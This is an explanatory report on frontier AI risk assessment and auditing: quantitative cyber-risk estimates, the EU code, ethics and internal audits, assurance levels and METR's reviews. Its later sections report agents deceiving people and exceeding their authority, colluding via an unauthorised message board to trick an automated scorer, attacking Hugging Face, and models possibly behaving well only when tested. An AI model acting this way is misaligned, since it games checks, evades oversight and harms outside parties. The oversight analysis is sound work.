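The most detailed published attempt is the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, whose lead author works at the research organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it.

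The nine human experts assessed only one of these scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven, most of all for phishing, and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data and so left out some of the rare, very expensive attacks that had raised the average.

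The simulated experts' probability estimates were, on average, within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and in the scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because the results depend so heavily on who makes the estimates.

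GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers a narrower problem, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. The researchers studied past outbreaks such as WannaCry and NotPetya and found that attackers' main obstacle is developing "elite exploits", which take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. They also surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available. They disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

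Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that all leading companies could share. Their rough estimate implies that public access to a model that could complete a whole cyberattack would add about $67 billion in harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. The researchers chose many inputs for illustration and took some success rates from SaferAI's work, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

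The threshold they propose is better supported because it does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate clearly above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Even this simple measurement is imprecise, since 2 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. For biological risk, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

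*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, published as a workbook, that gives up some precision to cover a wider range of risks. An assessor works through a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and then the ways each could lead to harm. The assessor places each risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability, and the workbook combines the results in a report card. Broad bands seem a good choice for risks with little history, though two risks in the same band may differ greatly.

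### What the EU code asks for

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out much the same sequence of work, although Commitment 8 does not create a separate post for it. A company that signs the code must write scenarios for each systemic risk, gather outside information such as incident data and forecasts, and test the model. It must then model the risk and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

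The code accepts an estimate expressed as a probability distribution, a range of percentages and euros, or a single word such as "moderate". It requires methods that are at least "state of the art" but doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what the state of the art is. A company can therefore meet this part of the code with an estimate that its council could not compare with a numerical tolerance.

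The code is stricter about decisions. Companies must set out in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, usually with measurable tiers based on what a model can do. They must include a safety margin for test errors and failed safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, a company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

Before releasing a model, the company must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and explains the uncertainties and assumptions behind it. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is one of the code's best provisions, because a company that has written down what would prove it wrong will find it harder to ignore that evidence later. After release, the company must monitor the model for signs that the risk has become unacceptable.

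### Are the numbers false precision?

Critics of quantitative risk estimates have a strong case. The $2 million in the example depends on a guess about the multiplier, though it looks like a measurement. Busy council members may remember the figure and forget the range. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". An analyst under pressure could also turn a refusal into an approval by changing a multiplier from 2.5 to 2, and few council members would notice.

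But a decision made without numbers depends on the same guesses. If an executive in the example calls the risk "low" and approves the release, they are in effect assuming that the multiplier is below 2.25. Writing the figure down lets other experts challenge it. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of a "significant" increase is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easy to check.

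The reply is more convincing for cybercrime, where analysts can learn from thousands of past attacks, than for engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI, which have almost no precedents. For the latter two, a dollar figure would add little. Drawing the chain of steps that leads to harm still helps, because it shows which step is hardest for an attacker and which claims nobody has tested. The analyst can then give a wide probability range and acknowledge that it rests on judgement.

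Critics are right that a single figure is dangerous, which is a good reason to ban single figures from council papers but not to go back to words like "low".

### What the council should receive

The analyst should give the council a range, the assumptions behind it, and a list of what would change the answer. For the ransomware example, this fits on one page.

| Item | What the analyst would write |
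|---|---|
| Range | $0 to $12 million a year in added losses, with a middle estimate of $2 million and an average of $5.6 million |
| Comparison with the tolerance | Over the $5 million limit if the limit applies to the average, and under it if the limit applies to the middle estimate |
| Main assumptions | Half of the criminals try to use the model, safeguards block 80% of them, and the model does not make attacks more frequent |
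| Least certain number | The multiplier, which five experts put between 1 and 4 |
| What would change the answer | A multiplier above 2.25, or evidence that criminals with the model attack more often |
| Left out | Other kinds of attack, and victims outside this group of companies |
| Cheapest way to reduce the risk | Raise the share of assisted criminals blocked from 80% to about 92% |

The council should see that two of the five experts expect losses far above the tolerance, which the average alone would not show. The council would also be wise to agree in advance what happens when the range extends above the tolerance, as it does here. A cautious rule is to treat the risk as unacceptable until the company improves its safeguards or finds better evidence. That rule will delay some safe models, so it suits severe harms better than minor ones.

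The safety officer needs the same page before deciding whether to approve the release, but the analyst should send it to the council directly. Someone who did not build the estimate should check the calculation and try a few different assumptions.

The company should also keep every old estimate, including those for models it decided not to release. After a few years, the council can check the analyst's forecasts whose outcomes are known, such as how many malicious users would get past a filter. If events that the analyst called 10% likely have happened a third of the time, the council will know to widen the next range.

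## The ethics auditor and internal audit

The systemic-risk analyst estimates severe harms, but a model can also cause smaller harms to many people. An ethics auditor checks whether a system or organisation meets commitments on fairness, honesty with users, user privacy and the protection of children and other vulnerable people. A company's internal auditors check whether its safety controls work.

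Ordinary quality testing can miss ethical failures. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) gives the example of a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. An engineer who tests only for reliability would pass the plant, and might also pass an AI system that works as designed but treats some users badly.

### The steps of an ethics audit

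Researchers such as Mökander and Floridi call this practice ethics-based auditing. The standard for the audit may come from an industry guideline, but is often the company's own list of principles. Raji and colleagues devised a five-stage procedure for a company's own staff: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez found in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) that working auditors follow roughly these stages, though the documents they produce vary between audits.

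A hypothetical developer promises that its assistant will serve people equally well whatever dialect of English they write in. The safety council wants to know whether this is true when people ask about their health.

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, which includes the model version, its uses and the groups of people who might be harmed. Raji and colleagues recommend settling this by studying the system's purpose and similar products, with little or no use of the system itself. One of their two invented examples is a tool for detecting child abuse, where an error could separate a family or leave a child in danger. The other is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It could fail autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling, even though it seems harmless. A company can get a good result by keeping the scope narrow,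 so the auditor should record anything the company refused to include.

Next, the auditor has to turn the promise into a measurable standard, because "equally well" could mean many things. The company might decide that the share of correct answers may differ by no more than 3 percentage points between dialects. It should choose this number before the test, just as a board should set its risk tolerance in advance. Some of these choices are moral. A tool for detecting child abuse that raises fewer false alarms will usually miss more real cases, and no statistical method can determine the right balance.

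Collecting evidence usually takes longer than people expect. The auditor finds out who built the system, interviews them, and reads the design records and descriptions of the training data. In the photo-booth example, the data descriptions show that only 22% of the faces belonged to people over 46, a good reason to test the booth on older customers. If documents are missing, the auditor may have to ask the engineers to write them. Wu (2025), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, criticises most ethics-based auditing for starting from preset principles and examining a model only after its developers have built it. Wu proposes "ethnographic audit trails", which record what developers actually do. These would help explain why a team accepted a weakness, although engineers may write less candidly if they know an auditor will read the records.

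The auditor then tests the assistant with 1,000 health questions, each written in both standard English and another dialect. Doctors mark the answers without knowing which version of the question produced them. The assistant gets 92% right in standard English and 84% in the other dialect. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the assistant clearly fails the 3-point standard.

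The finding should state the standard, the evidence, the likely harm and a recommended repair. The company could truthfully say that its assistant is 84% accurate in the second dialect, but users of that dialect get twice as many wrong answers, 16% against 8%. The report should include both the accuracy figure and this comparison.

Management then has to respond in writing. It can fix the problem, dispute the finding or accept the risk, and one named person should be responsible for the result by a fixed date. At the follow-up, the auditor should use new questions, because engineers may have trained the model on the old ones. The auditor should check the accuracy for each dialect as well as the gap between dialects, because a company could close the gap by making the answers in standard English worse.

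### How ethics auditors work in practice

Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 AI ethics auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. They had approached 100 people. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the other five audited their own systems.

Most interviewees said that companies sought audits because of regulation, especially the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. The second reason was concern for reputation, often after a public scandal. There was much less agreement that pressure from the public, investors or boards mattered. One auditor complained that companies talked about AI ethics but gave it no budget, and blamed the lack of clear regulation.

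The auditors also lacked clear standards. They had no agreed tests even for bias, one of the most studied problems in the field. Some clients asked how to interpret a new rule when neither the auditor nor the regulator knew. One internal auditor had planned to define fairness, measure it and sort models into fair and unfair, but gave up after reading more about the subject.

The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its result), which regulators emphasised and auditors could measure most easily. Honesty to users and the protection of vulnerable people got less attention. Auditors spent most of their time with technical staff and rarely spoke to the public or vulnerable groups. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes the same gap and warns of "participation washing", which could happen if a company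 consulted these groups but gave them no influence over the result.

Many auditors had no specific measure of success, and some had never considered the question. Nearly all their reports were for the client alone. Some auditors also built models to improve a client's performance or reduce bias, and someone who has helped repair a model is badly placed to audit it later. Outside auditors often hoped for more consulting work from the same client.

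The interviews also showed some benefits. One auditor described removing 20 input variables from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which greatly reduced its unequal effect on different groups. Other auditors got companies to keep a list of their models and record where the data came from. Many clients had been unable to do this, which made their systems very hard to assess.

The study is useful but dated. The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, and the internal auditors worked in finance, telecommunications, retail and insurance, so the results provide little direct evidence about frontier developers. The sample may also favour people who believe in their profession, but the auditors often described their work in unflattering terms, which makes their accounts more credible.

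Mökander and Floridi's *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) examines a single company, the drug maker AstraZeneca, in more depth. The interview questions covered what constraints staff had met and whether the audit procedure made anyone personally accountable. Large companies' main difficulties with these audits are familiar management problems, such as getting independent-minded divisions to use the same standard. A frontier developer with one main product line should find that easier.

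### What internal audit adds

Raji and colleagues use "internal audit" to mean any audit by a company's own staff. In corporate governance, the term means only the permanent unit that forms the third line in the three lines model. Its head, often called the chief audit executive, usually reports to the board's audit committee.

Schuett (2023) argues in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that leading AI developers should set up an internal audit team. His main argument is that the board depends on executives for information and needs someone to check whether it is reliable. For instance, a chief risk officer might tell directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit might report that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

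In the paper's 2024 revision, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett gives several reasons why a company's safety tests might mislead its board. Staff may never have tested for a particular ability. Laboratory results may not predict how the model behaves in real use. The testers may have built the model and want it to succeed. The model may also behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. Internal auditors could examine how staff choose their tests and challenge convenient interpretations of the results. They could also give employees someone they trust to report misconduct to, without sending sensitive information outside the company.

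The unit does not need to be large. Schuett suggests starting with a head and two full-time auditors, then growing to between three and five auditors over two years. A single audit might take two people two to four weeks. They would read documents, attend meetings and repeat some of the risk team's calculations. They could also run experiments, such as asking an engineer to break a rule and seeing whether anyone notices, which tests a control much better than asking its owner whether it works.

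Schuett acknowledges several weaknesses of internal audit. Auditors annoy busy researchers and can delay releases, and management may gain influence over them. The evidence that internal audit helps comes from other industries and mostly concerns outcomes such as fraud and financial performance. Good candidates are also rare, because few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. In a survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that these developers should have an internal audit team, but this shows only that specialists support the idea.

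The unit still seems worth having, because it costs little compared with training a frontier model. Its benefit depends heavily on whom the company hires and whether the directors act on its findings.

### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues divide the design of an internal audit unit into four choices. The last column of the table gives a reasonable starting point for a large developer.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off | Starting point |
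|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, the systems around it, or the company's governance | Direct evidence of danger against cost and delay | All three, with most time on the largest risks |
| Staffing | In-house, shared with outside specialists, or outsourced | Secrecy and inside knowledge against visible independence | An in-house head who brings in specialists |
| Frequency | Yearly, more often, after a trigger, or continuous | Fresh findings against disruption | Yearly, with extra reviews after incidents |
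| Access | Policies, procedures, staff and incident records, or technical material | Stronger conclusions against the risk of leaks | Everything the audit needs, under supervision where necessary |

An audit of the model itself checks whether the tests for dangerous abilities are accurate and whether the filters withstand attack. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. The results also go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills, but this kind of audit doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

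Governance audits check whether the right people made a decision with the right information. They are the cheapest type, but they can miss poor protection at a company with excellent paperwork. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but failed to patch known software flaws before attackers exploited them in 2017. Their sample audit plan allots 100 working days to tests of hacking ability, 100 to safety filters and 80 to incident response.

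In-house auditors know the company well and can examine confidential material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Auditors who come from the safety team need a waiting period before they audit controls they helped design. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head who can call in specialists. This lets the company restrict the most sensitive material to its own auditors, as long as everyone knows who is responsible for each finding. A company can also change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

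Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, which may be too slow for frontier AI. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. In November, it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An audit plan written that summer could have been out of date by winter. Revising the plan every quarter causes little disruption, because it mostly takes the chief auditor's time. Repeating the audits every quarter would take safety staff away from their work, so it makes sense only for the fastest-changing risks or after a serious failure. If something unexpected happens, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

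Software can also check some controls continuously, for example by flagging any account that gains access to an unreleased model without approval. This saves staff from repeatedly gathering records. But somebody then has to check the software, which a company could easily forget to do.

Deciding how much access to give auditors is the hardest choice. Policies and organisation charts are fairly safe to share but show only what the company intends. Procedures show how a control should work, while interviews and incident records show whether staff follow them. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Technical material, such as system logs and model weights, gives the strongest evidence about a model but is the most dangerous to leak. A company can reduce the danger by letting auditors examine it only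 in a secure room, for a limited time, while software records what they do.

If the company still refuses access, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain what evidence is missing. Professional standards distinguish this from reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to support a firm conclusion. If the auditor offers only limited assurance for three years in a row, the board should ask who is withholding the evidence.

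### Which developers have internal audit

In 2023, Schuett found from public filings that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia appeared to have internal audit teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not appear to have their own, though Alphabet's auditors could presumably examine Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. He reached a similar conclusion about frontier developers in 2024, but noted that companies may have teams that they don't disclose or that go by another name.

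A listed company may also have an internal audit team that spends nearly all its time on accounts, fraud and ordinary computer security, and little on AI safety. Anthropic is a partial exception to the lack of company-wide checks that Gomez and colleagues found. Its internal stress-testing team reviewed a 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, and METR reviewed the report externally. But reviewing one report is much narrower than permanently auditing all the company's controls.

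This may soon change, because the White House accord requires its signatories to form an internal checking team by the end of 2026. Anthropic is also preparing to go public, and most public companies have internal auditors. In either case, outsiders should ask whether the team reports to the board and whether its written remit includes catastrophic risk.

### How many approvals to check

Suppose a developer approves 2,000 requests a year from staff to use an unreleased model. Its policy requires a security check before each approval. Reading every file would take months, so the auditor checks a random sample.

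If staff skipped the check in 5% of cases, each randomly chosen file has a 95% chance of looking fine. The chance that all 59 files in a sample look fine is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5%, so a sample of 59 gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped check. The auditor would need a much larger sample to have the same chance of finding a rarer failure.

| Share of approvals that skipped the check | Chance that 59 files reveal at least one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
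|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

These figures assume a large number of approvals. If there were only 100 and five had skipped the check, 45 files would be enough.

If the auditor finds no skipped checks in 59 files, they can say with 95% confidence that staff skipped the check less than 5% of the time. That could still mean nearly 100 unchecked approvals among the 2,000. If the auditor finds one skipped check, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. The auditor should then take a larger sample and find out why staff skipped it.

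The auditor has to draw the sample of approval files personally, since a manager could choose tidy ones. Even a random sample will miss anyone who got access without asking for approval, because they have no file. The auditor should therefore also select accounts that have used the model and look for each one's approval.

The auditor should read the file for every major release rather than a sample. A developer might have a dozen major releases a year, and if it skipped a safety test for one of them, an auditor who read six files at random would have a 50% chance of missing it. Reading all twelve takes little extra time, and a single missed step could matter a great deal. The auditor should also read every approval granted as an exception or in the last days before a launch, when people are most likely to cut corners.

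### Where the two kinds of audit overlap

Ethics auditors and internal auditors use many of the same methods. Both compare what a company does with what it promised, and need logs, interviews and honest records to do so. Schuett suggests that internal audit could also check whether a company follows its ethics principles. An ethics auditor on the company's staff can sensibly work in the internal audit unit.

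The ethics auditor and the internal auditor can also disagree. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted user conversations before investigators could use them to understand an incident. The internal auditor recommends keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days, which would help prevent a repeat. But an ethics auditor might object if the company had promised users to delete their data sooner. The board should hear both views, because either auditor alone could recommend a change that breaks one of the company's other promises.

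A company can pass an ethics audit while one of its controls on catastrophic risk fails, sometimes because the auditor never looked at that control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An audit of bias and privacy in OpenAI's public products would not have tested whether the company could contain its agents.

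The other reason is that fairness tests usually measure how a system treats ordinary users on average, while an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. That average looks excellent, but if each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through. An auditor of catastrophic risks therefore has to look for the worst case and check whether anyone would notice repeated failed attempts before one succeeds.

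One person should not normally do both jobs. Few people can assess both the treatment of vulnerable users and the security of model weights, and someone who tries will probably spend more time on the subject they know better. A large developer should have separate specialists under one head of internal audit, with a shared plan so that they don't interview the same engineers twice. A small developer could give both jobs to one auditor and hire outside experts for the parts the auditor can't judge.

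The ethics auditor should also be independent of the company's ethics team. That team usually helps write the principles and advises on products, so it would be checking its own work. Its position may also be weak, since *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes the mandate and decision-making power of such teams as precarious. An auditor who reports to the board has better protection.

### Do ethics audits whitewash companies?

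Critics say that companies buy ethics audits to improve their image. A common example is HireVue, which sells AI for assessing job applicants. It hired ORCAA, the auditing firm of Cathy O'Neil, author of a well-known book on harmful algorithms. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the audit covered one narrow use of the software, and HireVue presented the result as clearing it of wrongdoing. O'Neil declined to discuss the details. According to the report, a company could easily use an audit to make a product look legitimate because nobody had agreed what a good audit in this field looks like.

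The interviews by Schiff and colleagues give the critics more support. Companies negotiated the scope of their audits and kept nearly all the reports to themselves. A company could therefore choose an easy question, get a favourable answer and advertise it.

But some of the same interviewees described companies that changed their models after an audit, and a confidential audit does little for publicity. Motives were often mixed, and some companies that began auditing out of fear of the press or regulators later found that it made their models better. Even a company that wants only good publicity may end up listing its models and fixing a fault.

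The charge is fair when a company controls both the scope of the audit and what the public hears about the result. Outside auditors can prevent much of this with a contract that lets them publish the scope, the standard and a list of what they did not examine, and correct the company if it misrepresents their findings. California's registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, may help remove dishonest ones, but it will not settle what counts as fair treatment. Even an honest auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the client pays for the audit and can hire someone else.

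Internal audits carry less risk of whitewashing, provided the company does not advertise them. The greater danger is that management ignores the findings. The board can guard against this by keeping a list of unresolved findings and the date each fix was due. If the same problem appears three years in a row, the board should ask why the company pays for audits without acting on them.

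## What third-party watchdogs do and what they have found

When a board ignores its internal auditors, people outside the company may never hear about it. A third-party watchdog can tell regulators or the public, but only about what it has seen. Some watchdogs test unreleased models inside the company, some review the company's own risk report, and others rely on public information.

### What watchdogs can see

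METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio (a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks) and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute sometimes get access that ordinary users do not have. They may test a model before its release or without its safety filters, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. One successful demonstration can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that a model lacks one is harder because a better test might have revealed it. These watchdogs also can't vouch for models or departments they never saw.

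A watchdog that reviews a company's risk report checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If it receives the unredacted text, it can also tell the public whether the redactions hide anything important. But the company chooses most of the evidence, so the watchdog is unlikely to discover a bad test result that nobody mentioned, though it may spot a poor argument or catch a false statement if an interview contradicts it.

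Several third-party watchdogs work mainly from public information. The Future of Life Institute grades leading developers in its AI Safety Index, SaferAI rates companies' risk management, and the Midas Project tracks whether companies keep their published promises. These groups can compare every company, including those that refuse access, and establish that a company has no policy on a particular risk or has quietly weakened one. They usually can't tell whether staff follow the policy.

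Public information can also give the wrong picture of how fast risks are growing. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but scores for its unreleased models ruled that out.

The same organisation can work in several of these ways. METR has assessed models from OpenAI and Anthropic in partnership with those companies, and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement. Readers should therefore check what access even a reputable watchdog had for each report.

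### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much people can rely on an audit. The level describes the auditor's confidence rather than grading the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can largely rule out |
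|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the parts examined are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results in the areas examined |
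| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and checks on computer hardware | Very little | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company |

Suppose a company claims it tested a model's hacking ability before release. At level 1, the auditor reads the company's account and runs some separate tests. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks the release records, and confirms that customers are using the model the company tested. At level 3, the auditor follows the release decision as it happens. At level 4, several teams also check the computing records for a second model the company has kept secret.

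Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 may be justified only for something like a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

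Practice fell far short of this when the paper appeared in January 2026. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they typically assessed a model once, although companies often changed their systems afterwards. Some companies mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. The paper describes METR's 2025 review of a risk report from Anthropic as one of the first level 1 audits. It predicted that level 2 would become possible by mid-2026 and level 3 perhaps in early 2027, but only with heavy investment.

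### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for the models then in use.

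METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, an internal critique, sample test data and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It sent Anthropic a checklist of the facts the report's argument depended on, but could not publish the answers.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 could be reasoning towards harmful ends in ways Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, though METR thought this unlikely. It found the redactions small and reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the redacted information about how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

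An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, as Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then. This is good evidence that the review improved the report, but someone who reads only the final text will underestimate how much was wrong with the report's first draft. It would help if every watchdog published both counts, as METR did.

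In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its next review, in May, was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, citing in part a staff survey about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

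A reviewer asked only whether the risk was low would have said yes, and a safety council would not have learned that the company's own evidence was inadequate. Councils should also ask reviewers whether they would reach the same conclusion from the company's evidence alone.

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that one of the company's filters for chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody had noticed for eleven months. METR's published reviews covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so METR could easily have missed the gap. In October, METR questioned the method behind the misalignment section but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

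For its much deeper November review, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

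Staff who used the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from interviews and informal polls, which have much the same weaknesses as the survey METR had criticised in May. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence, though Anthropic supplied them and calculated the index itself.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's staff disagreed about some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about the acceleration. Some of the redacted findings were among those that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors and show others how to go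 faster. The concern about showing others how to go faster is serious, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR on the points that matter most.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall view of the risk in at least four of the five reviews, which may simply mean that the risk was low. But agreement on the overall risk does not show whether a company has reached one of its own thresholds. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for automated research. This was her personal reading of her colleagues' November report and Anthropic's policy.

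### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of one company's report can't show whether its problems are common in the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, drew on a pilot with four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how staff used and monitored AI.

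METR examined whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment", which is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do this. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR could publish, but the public report did not need their approval.

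METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become more likely within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew its evidence on means partly from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. It found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial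 tests in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

METR gave weight to real incidents and little to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, which makes its findings on motive more convincing. But it depended on the companies to report their incidents, and a company that monitored its agents badly would have had fewer to report.

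METR is unusually frank about the report's limits. Any company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether one did. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor central to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The report is therefore reasonable evidence about the industry, but it is little help to someone choosing between OpenAI and Google.

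### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave for the attack in their chains of thought was to learn how the automatic scorer worked and trick it. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts so that they could gather information for the rest.

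An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5%.

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw chains of thought. They could not run the internal model that had done most of the hacking because OpenAI had deactivated it.

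The agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators therefore could not tell the public whether OpenAI had contained the problem, though they could explain the attack in detail.

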